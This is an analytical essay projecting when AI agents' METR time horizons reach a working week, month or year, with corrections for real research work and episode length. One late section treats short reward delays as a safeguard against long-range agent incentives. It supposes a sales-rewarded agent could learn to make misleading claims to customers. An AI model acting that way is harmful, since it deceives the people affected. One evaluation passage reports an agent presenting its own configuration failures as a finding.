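METR extended its scale with newer tasks, TH2, as part of an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The researchers add in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the additions are tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. One open-ended task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

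Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives neither an interval nor a success rate, so the figure cannot be compared directly with those in the table. If it is a 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra has reached a week, one of the two lengths that matter for the forecast, at least on tasks whose results a program can check.

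The human times are the weak point. Timing four professionals on one 40-hour task would take 160 hours of paid work, and METR already relied on estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1. If estimates for the new tasks are no better than the old ones, a task that METR lists at 40 hours could easily take from 10 hours to 160, or about a working month. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate or underestimate long projects would bias the measured horizon.

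### Why the curve is not a failure rate per hour

A horizon of 16 hours can look like a breakdown rate, as if an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a long task. The idea has some appeal. When METR announced the measure in March 2025, Bloom and colleagues wrote that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the individual steps. If the risk really were constant, an agent's chance of success would halve with every additional 16 hours of human time. The curve in the worked example, with its β of 0.6, gives quite different predictions:

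| Human time | Fitted curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 31% | 18% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 12% | 0.1% |

For month-long tasks, the fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed about one time in eight, while assuming a constant failure rate gives a success rate more than 100 times lower. Time Horizon 1.1 provides no evidence for either prediction beyond 30 hours.

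A constant failure rate fits the data poorly on shorter tasks. It would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, giving 80% horizons of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and nearly 4 hours for Opus 4.6. The fitted 80% horizons are 25 minutes and about 70 minutes. Occasional failures on trivial tasks explain part of the gap. But even in Barry's test, where Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon was only a little over 2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours under a constant rate.

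Repeated runs are stronger evidence against a constant failure rate. With a constant rate, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of passing each run of any two-hour task, and six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. But METR found that GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and failed every run on another third. Across all the systems and tasks in their data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all had the same result in 83% of cases. With METR's kind of curve and independent runs, the expected figure is about 60%.

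Much of an agent's 50% success rate comes from differences between tasks. The agent fails some two-hour tasks every time because they require something it can't do, and it has no trouble with others. Longer tasks are more likely to include something the agent can't do, which is enough to make its success rate fall as the time a human needs increases, even if the agent never gets less reliable as it works.

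A more flexible version of the failure-rate idea does fit the data. One of Barry's alternatives was a Weibull curve, a survival model that lets the risk of failure rise or fall over time. It predicted held-out results about as well as METR's own curve. But the fit uses only whether each run passed, not when it went wrong. Its time axis compares tasks of different lengths and does not follow an agent through a single task. If some tasks are impossible for an agent and others are easy, the curve will show a falling failure rate, because the tasks it cannot do drop out early. A falling rate therefore does not show that the agent is less likely to fail in its fifth hour on a task than in its first.

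The difference affects how much a second attempt helps. If failures were independent, an agent with a 50% chance of success would succeed at least once in two tries 75% of the time. An agent with a record like GPT-5's, and even odds on the remaining third of the tasks, would do so only about 58% of the time. The difference also affects training, because the method in the bug-fixing example discards any task on which all attempts get the same reward. An agent with that record would learn nothing from roughly two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

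## Projecting when horizons reach a week and a month

If task horizons keep doubling at a fixed rate, the time they need to reach a target is

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon).

A 16-hour horizon needs log₂(2.5) ≈ 1.3 doublings to reach a working week of 40 hours, 3.4 to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 7.0 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. Going from a month to a year therefore takes slightly more doublings than going from 16 hours to a month.

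### Which doubling time to use

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' horizons against their release dates. The result depends heavily on how far back the line starts. METR published these figures for its original and enlarged task sets:

| Models released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
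| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row gives the familiar doubling time of seven months. It covers the longest period, but the two task sets agree on it partly because METR reused its old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both fits. In the second row, growth looks faster on the newer tasks because they lowered older models' horizons and raised recent ones. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the figures since 2024.

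Estimates over short periods can change quickly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, an average of roughly 156 days over the two years. METR's later fit, which used the original tasks but several more models, gave 109 days from 2024 onwards.

Another reason to be careful with the faster figures is that, after 2023, the leading models passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found growth unusually easy.

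Measuring growth from one hour upwards avoids this problem. On the newer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour when Anthropic released it in late February 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in early April 2026. That is four doublings in a little over 13 months, or one every 102 days. The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, gives a doubling time of 70 to 132 days. Even 132 days is much shorter than seven months, so 131 days is a cautious estimate of the recent pace, and 196 days is better treated as a slowdown scenario.

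### The projected dates

Starting from 16 hours in early April 2026, the formula gives these dates for a 50% chance of success:

| Doubling time | Working week (40 hours) | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | December 2026 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | October 2028 |
| 109 days (3.6 months) | August 2026 | April 2027 | May 2028 |
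| 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Every date moves 0.9 doublings later if the horizon in April was 8.5 hours, and 1.8 doublings earlier if it was 55 hours, in which case models had already passed a working week. Across this range of horizons, models would reach a working month between November 2026 and October 2027 at 131 days per doubling, or between February 2027 and July 2028 at 196 days. November 2026 has already passed, and the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is still well short of a month, so a 55-hour horizon in April is hard to reconcile with the shorter doubling times.

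OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If we treat its reported week as a 50% horizon and restart the projection from there, the horizon reaches a working month in June 2027 with a doubling time of 131 days, and in October 2027 with one of 196 days. The June date matches the earlier projection because a 16-hour horizon in April, doubling every 131 days, would have reached 40 hours in late September. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because neither starting figure is precise.

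An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 131 delays the projected date for a horizon of one working week by about three months, and for one working year by 15 months.

### If the true horizon is shorter

If the true horizon is k times shorter than the measured one, the projected date for every target is later by the same log₂(k) doublings, because log₂(k × target ÷ horizon) = log₂(k) + log₂(target ÷ horizon).

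| True horizon is shorter by a factor of | Doublings lost | Delay at 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 21 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 30 | 4.9 | 32 months | 21 months | 14 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 43 months | 29 months | 19 months |

Large errors in the horizon therefore cause fairly modest delays, as long as growth continues. For example, ErnestScribbler considered a shared error in human times of a factor of 2.3, which would move every date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

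The same rule gives the delay from requiring a higher success rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so at 131 days per doubling, requiring 80% success delays each date by about ten months. The right success rate depends on which step of the forecast it is used for. People deciding whether to hand over month-long projects will probably want at least 80%. A developer can train a model on tasks it often fails, because training that compares attempts needs both successes and failures.

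The rule assumes that k stays constant. If the gap between measured and true horizons is widening, true horizons are growing more slowly than measured ones. For example, if measured horizons double every 131 days and the gap doubles every 13 months, true horizons double about every 196 days. A widening gap is worse for the forecast than a large but constant one because it changes the growth rate as well as the starting point.

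### Published crossing dates

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran a similar projection in October for *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will use coding agents to replace bought software. They fitted a line to METR's data on leading models since 2023 and found a doubling time of 129 days. To see how much the result depended on particular models, they refitted the line 10,000 times, each time to models drawn at random from their data with repeats allowed, and noted when it crossed each target.

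Their trend line reaches a working week around December 2026 and a working month around September 2027. The middle 90% of the resampled dates for a working month run from April 2027 to February 2028. A fit that starts in 2019 gives November 2027 for a working week and November 2028 for a working month. At 80% success, the two fits put a working month between September 2028 and August 2030.

The September date is three months later than the June date in the table above, despite almost the same doubling time, because the two projections start from different points. Malo and colleagues extend a line that runs through the middle of the data and leave out any model with a horizon above 16 hours, including Mythos Preview. Their dates imply that the line passes through roughly 10 hours in April 2026. A fitted line is less sensitive to one noisy measurement, but it can lag behind the best model,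 which is the one that matters for this forecast.

The slower trend line has a bigger problem because it implies a horizon of about five hours in April 2026, when METR had already measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Current models are well above that line, so its November 2028 date would hold only if growth slowed enough for the line to catch up.

The resampling shows how the dates vary with the choice of models but, as Malo and colleagues note, not with METR's choice of tasks, so the real uncertainty is wider than April 2027 to February 2028.

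### How earlier forecasts did

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that in under five years agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), projects that the trend will reach month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. If horizons doubled every 196 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, they would reach 16 hours in April 2027 and a working month in February 2029. METR has already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in a model released a year before the April 2027 date.

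Malo and colleagues tested the older trend more systematically. They fitted a line only to leading models released before late February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times longer. At seven months per doubling, that is about a year ahead of the trend. The eight results aren't independent, because METR used many of the same tasks throughout and developers build each model on what they learned from the last.

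Ajeya Cotra's forecast also proved too low, and much sooner. On January 14, 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised that to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. On March 5, after Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by year's end. Growth from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling every 108 days, close to METR's doubling time since 2024 on the original tasks. If the report about GPT-6 Astra is right, the horizon reached the top of her January range by September.

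Forecasts of a sudden jump have done worse. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, included a curve on which the growth rate rises. A commenter on tdo's forum thread pointed out that this curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 was still at about 70 minutes in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was at 3.1 hours in April.

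A trend that starts in 2023 or later fits the record better than either the seven-month trend or the steepest curves, but this is partly hindsight. The recent trend has had little time to fail, and METR's task set stopped giving reliable measurements just as the first real test arrived.

### Why growth might slow

The main argument for a slowdown is that developers can't keep raising the share of training computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. That share used to be small, so developers could increase it very quickly without a larger total budget. If it rises from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets fifty times as much computing power from the same budget, but it can then double only once more before it uses the whole budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If this shift caused the fast growth in task horizons since 2024, their doubling time should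 drift back towards seven months.

The timing fits the argument, since growth sped up while developers were expanding reinforcement learning. But the argument also implies a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and the measurements from February and April 2026 show no sign of one. Even if growth does slow, it need not return to exactly the old rate, because developers may find other ways to improve training.

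Horizons may instead follow an S-shaped curve and level off. METR rejects this curve because it has seen no evidence of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. But if the data can't locate a ceiling, they also can't rule out a fairly near one.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on real work to argue that the extrapolations are already failing. Between June and October 2026, the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than projections from METR's chart. If that pattern holds, the gap described above is widening, and horizons will reach a given length later on useful work than on benchmark tasks, by a growing margin.

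Only a severe slowdown would much delay the point when horizons on the benchmark reach a working month. If horizons double every 131 days until the end of 2026, they will be about 66 hours by then. If the doubling time then rises to 196 days, horizons reach a working month in September 2027 instead of June, and a working year in August 2029 instead of October 2028. To delay the working month beyond 2028, the doubling time would have to rise to about 18 months in January 2027 and stay there.

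### Why growth might speed up

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If better models make that research faster, each doubling of the task horizon could take less time than the one before.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also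 acknowledges that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

The assessment changed some forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from it that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they all now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI system so good at research that a company would rather keep it than its human researchers. Members of the same group wrote *AI 2027*, whose steepest curve predicted faster progress than occurred, but this time they are responding to a measurement that surprised them.

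A doubling in the pace of general progress can't be converted exactly into horizon growth. But METR's comparison period largely overlaps with the one in which horizons doubled every 89 days, so twice that pace would mean a doubling every six or seven weeks. Naam's article gives a similar rate. It converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, into METR's units and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on September 1, up from 3.1 hours in April, or one doubling every 47 days. But Naam presents the figure as an example of how extrapolations mislead, and it is hard to reconcile with the report about GPT-6 Astra, since a model with a 50% horizon of one working week and a curve like Mythos Preview's would have an 80% horizon of around seven hours.

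A gentler acceleration changes the near dates only slightly. Suppose the first doubling after April 2026 takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a working month in May 2027 instead of June 2027, and a working year in February 2028 instead of October 2028. Mathematically, it becomes infinite in late 2029, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite 1,310 days. Nobody should take that date literally, but it shows why people who agree about the next year of growth can disagree widely about the end of the decade.

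### Whether a month-long task is harder than a week-long one

The trend could also bend upwards without faster research if very long tasks turn out to be no harder than moderately long ones. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long software project splits fairly naturally into parts. Most projects that take many months may just be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some acting as managers who divide up the work and keep records for the rest.

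Cotra thinks splitting large projects into smaller tasks for agents probably won't fully work, because people on these projects benefit from a sense of the whole that written task lists don't capture. Splitting a six-month project well enough for workers who lack that sense might itself be a two-month task. She still expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheaper than people and far more patient about documentation.

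METR's definition of a task excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces. If Cotra is right, agents could therefore finish projects that take a person months while their measured horizon is still about two weeks.

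## Correcting benchmark horizons for real work

The dates projected so far are for METR's benchmark. But developers would lengthen training episodes to make models better at useful work, and agents usually do worse on useful work than on benchmark tasks of the same length.

### How benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work

METR writes its tasks so that someone new to them can start from the instructions alone. In most jobs, people also rely on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the existing code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and thinks its human times are probably too long for an expert who does such work every day. Suppose a bug takes a contractor two hours to fix, but an employee who knows the software can fix it in 30 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon that fixes the bug saves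 the employee only 30 minutes, even if it performs as well on real work as on the benchmark.

Benchmark tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues found in the original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR found in follow-up work that performance drops substantially when results are scored holistically, on their overall quality, instead of algorithmically. Code that passes every test counts as a success on a benchmark, but a colleague reviewing it might send it back because it has no documentation or duplicates something the program already does.

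Most of METR's tasks involve software, and horizons in other fields can be very different. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of roughly two hours on software tasks but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. If that continues, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter will reach any given length 6.6 doublings later than software.

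Task length may not predict difficulty on some kinds of work, and an agent has no meaningful horizon where longer jobs aren't harder for it. The January note cites SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs, on which a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and the note has no explanation for the result.

The choice of tasks could also affect the growth rate. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in a year or two. Success on tasks chosen this way is likely to rise quickly, perhaps faster than success on ordinary work.

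### Judgment without quick feedback

Agents have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR's November update included research tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models are therefore getting better at this kind of work, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

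The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count a task done to this level as failed because someone still has to find and fix each mistake.

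One of those mistakes would have been hard for a program to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In ordinary coding, a failed test often exposes an error within minutes, but here the agent got no sign that its conclusion was wrong.

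Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

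### What OpenAI measured in its own research

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to coding agents, and its report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the basic method. An AI agent classified each task's outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. The tasks came from everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

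OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed on November 18 and used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered more than these differences in length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

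OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents do well and handed over more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. Handing over more ambitious tasks would lower it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Readers can't separate either effect from model improvements using the published success rates.

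Requiring work to be "unaided" also makes the test stricter than it looks. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of these interventions would have been unnecessary if the original request had been better. A researcher may give a vague instruction and expect to clarify it later, whereas METR's agents get complete instructions at the start.

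### A rough horizon for delegated research

These success rates are enough to estimate a horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the middles of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. October's log-odds were −0.16 at the first and −0.62 at the second, so they fell by 0.46 when the length doubled. If METR's kind of curve applies, success reaches 50% at 0.16/0.46 ≈ 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 2.2 hours. It reaches 80%, where the log-odds are 1.39, at about 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours, or 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives:

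| Horizon on delegated research | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every 153 days, not much slower than the 131 days on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon barely grew, because the October curve is flatter.

The 80% figures are much less reliable, since they extrapolate to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter band. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. The 50% horizon would change by only eight minutes.

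### Naam's argument

Naam compares 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark horizons for the same models. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam bases Google's internal figure on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam also compares the internal figures with the best models available anywhere on September 1. Those models have an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above.

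The factor of 33 is the better correction for a benchmark projection because it compares each model with itself. The factor of 133 also includes the difference between the best models and the ones OpenAI's researchers were using. If both factors were calculated from the same 12 minutes, the matched benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours. GPT-6 Astra has a reported one-week horizon at 50% success, and a model with that horizon should have one close to 6.6 hours at 80% success.

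Naam's evidence that the gap is widening, the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon, is also for 80% success. A benchmark horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 3.1-fold in seven months. Between the March and October estimates, the horizon on delegated research grew only 1.3-fold at 80% success, but at 50% it grew 2.6-fold, nearly as much as the benchmark. How far real work is falling behind the benchmark therefore depends heavily on the success rate.

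### How much of the gap is real

Naam derives benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines skills that don't always improve together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software. Converting the overall scores would therefore give Astra the longer horizon on METR's mostly software tasks, even though Fable's is probably longer.

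This kind of error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In April, METR directly measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is still about 15 times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI's internal work months later.

Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because the data they need do not exist. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so the benchmark has few such cases. If a fifth of delegated tasks of every length were impossible, even perfect agents could not exceed 80% success. Counting only the feasible tasks would raise October's success rates to 57.5% and 43.8%, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The factor of 33 would then shrink to about 12. A fair comparison requires knowing how often a skilled researcher would have succeeded at the same tasks.

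METR's human times are for newcomers, but OpenAI's estimates may be for researchers who already know the project. If they are, and a newcomer would take three times as long, the factor falls from 33 to 11. If a fifth of the tasks were also impossible, it would fall to about 4. The threefold difference and the one-fifth share are invented numbers, but neither is extreme.

The internal horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found horizon growth unusually easy on METR's tasks. If delegated research follows the same pattern, agents' horizons could grow from 12 to 30 minutes quite quickly, and the delay would be shorter than the factor of 33 suggests.

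Another reply is that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies in Naam's comparison. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) sets OpenAI's figures beside Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate can't be converted into a horizon or compared with OpenAI's rate of unaided success. Epoch's tests allow a more direct comparison, and the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied on them at 65%. Anthropic might still have a large lead in unreleased models or in how its staff use them.

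Other biases make the internal figures too favourable. Researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage and keep much of the rest. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. OpenAI also excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may be the ones that most resemble open-ended research. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

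A real gap of at least several-fold seems very likely, because Epoch's tests and METR's own findings on messy tasks also point to one. But 33 is only a rough central figure, and a factor of 10 would be just as defensible.

### What the gap does to the dates

By the log₂(k) rule, a constant factor of 33 delays a date by 5.04 doublings, which is about 22 months at 131 days per doubling or 32 to 33 months at 196. A factor of 10 delays it by 14 or 21 months, respectively.

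The next table projects the benchmark from Claude Mythos Preview's measurements in April 2026, and delegated research from the rough October estimates. It assumes that all four horizons grow at the same rate:

| Horizon | Starting length | Working month at 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 50% success | 16 hours | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Benchmark, 80% success | 3.1 hours | April 2028 | May 2029 |
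| Delegated research, 50% success | 2.2 hours | January 2029 | February 2030 |
| Delegated research, 80% success | 16 minutes | February 2030 | October 2031 |

The factor of 33 compares 80% horizons, so it doesn't apply directly to the best-known projections, which are for 50%. Adding 22 months to the first date in the table gives April 2029, which is ten months too early for 80% success on delegated research because it skips the step from 50% to 80% on the benchmark. April 2029 is also wrong for 50% success, because GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours at that level are about 18 times the 2.2 hours on delegated research, which makes the delay about 18 months instead of 22.

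The 18-fold gap is uncertain because it combines a second-hand benchmark figure with a curve drawn through two points. The 50% dates are still more relevant to training on month-long tasks, while the 80% dates are more relevant to deciding whether to rely on an agent for a month of work.

A widening gap would also lengthen the doubling time. If the 50% horizon on delegated research keeps doubling every 153 days, it reaches a working month in May 2029, only four months later than with a 131-day doubling time. The 80% horizon's slow growth between March and October implies a doubling time of about 19 months. At that rate it would reach a working month around 2041, although an error of a few percentage points in OpenAI's success rates could move that date by many years.

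## Converting human working time into episode length

A task that takes a person a month could make a training episode much shorter or longer than a month. An agent might finish the task in a day and a half, and the reward might arrive immediately or half a year later. Predicting when episodes will last a month therefore requires estimates of agent speed and reward delay, as well as the date when task horizons reach a working month.

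### Four measures of length

The length of an attempt can be measured in steps (single commands or tool calls) or tokens, as well as by human time, run time or reward delay. The reward delay is longest for the first action, and that delay is the length of the episode.

The following table uses invented figures for an agent that works five times as fast as a person and takes a step every 36 seconds.

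| Task | Human time | Run time | Steps | Longest reward delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of programming, scored by tests | 167 hours | 33 hours | 3,300 | 33 hours |
| The same work split evenly among ten agents | 167 hours | 3.3 hours each | 330 each | 3.3 hours |
| An advertisement, scored by three months of sales | 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 160 | 3 months |
| Setting up a ten-day experiment, scored by its result | 16 hours | 3.2 hours | 320 | 10 days |

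The advertisement takes the least human time and has by far the longest reward delay.

Researchers use "long-horizon" for several of these measures. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, think no single step count defines a long task. They describe an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes in a simulated software company. It had sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. They also note that repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, so a high step count may just reflect mistakes.

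### Which measure matters for myopia

The more steps an agent takes before the reward, the more planning it practices in training. An agent that issues 3,300 commands before the tests run has to follow a coherent plan, because an early design choice can make later work easy or impossible. Training on such tasks can reinforce choices whose benefits appear thousands of steps later. But if the tests run after 33 hours, consequences that appear the following week don't affect the reward.

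The reward delay determines how far into the future the agent's incentive extends. The advertising agent makes far fewer decisions, but training favours whatever sells over three months. That could include a claim that most customers don't realise is misleading until the fourth month.

Reward delay is a better measure than step count of how well myopic training works as a safeguard, because the more worrying investments, such as winning people's trust, take calendar time. Step count still matters, because a model that learns to plan over thousands of steps in day-long episodes could apply the same skill over weeks after deployment. The safeguard would weaken most if training combined thousands of steps with delays of weeks, which none of the tasks in the table does.

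The discount factor γ normally shrinks a reward once per action, regardless of how much time passes. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value even if the agent takes those steps within an hour, while a reward four steps away keeps 96% even if it takes a month to arrive. A developer could therefore choose a discount that looks very steep and still reward an agent for results a month away.

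The method in the bug-fixing example would give the first and last tokens of a month-long attempt equal credit for the result. Proximal policy optimization, another common method, instead scores each token separately using a learned estimate of future reward (*Resolving Action Bottleneck*, 2026).

### A working month at five times human speed

METR says only that agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because exact times vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the agent's software.

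Suppose an AI works five times as fast as a person. A task that takes a person 167 hours then takes the AI 167/5 ≈ 33 hours. For a run to last a calendar week, or 168 hours, the task has to take a person 5 × 168 = 840 hours, which is about five working months. Going from 167 hours to 840 takes log₂(840/167) ≈ 2.3 doublings, or about ten months if horizons double every 131 days.

By coincidence, a working month contains almost exactly as many hours as a calendar week. An agent that worked at human speed but never stopped would therefore need a week for a month-long task, and the extra doublings come to almost exactly log₂ of the speed:

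| Agent's speed relative to a person | Run time for a working month's task | Human time that fills a one-week run | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 7 days | 168 hours | none |
| 2× | 3.5 days | 336 hours | 4 months |
| 5× | 33 hours | 840 hours | 10 months |
| 10× | 17 hours | 1,680 hours | 14 months |

Projected forward from 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon on benchmark tasks reaches a working month in June 2027. If AI works five times as fast as people, tasks at the horizon fill a one-week run in April 2028. They fill a calendar-month run, equivalent to about 3,650 human hours or nearly two working years, in January 2029. With a doubling time of 196 days, the dates for filling these runs become May 2029 and June 2030. On the rough estimates for delegated research at OpenAI, the 50% horizon doesn't fill a one-week run until about November 2029, even at the faster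 rate.

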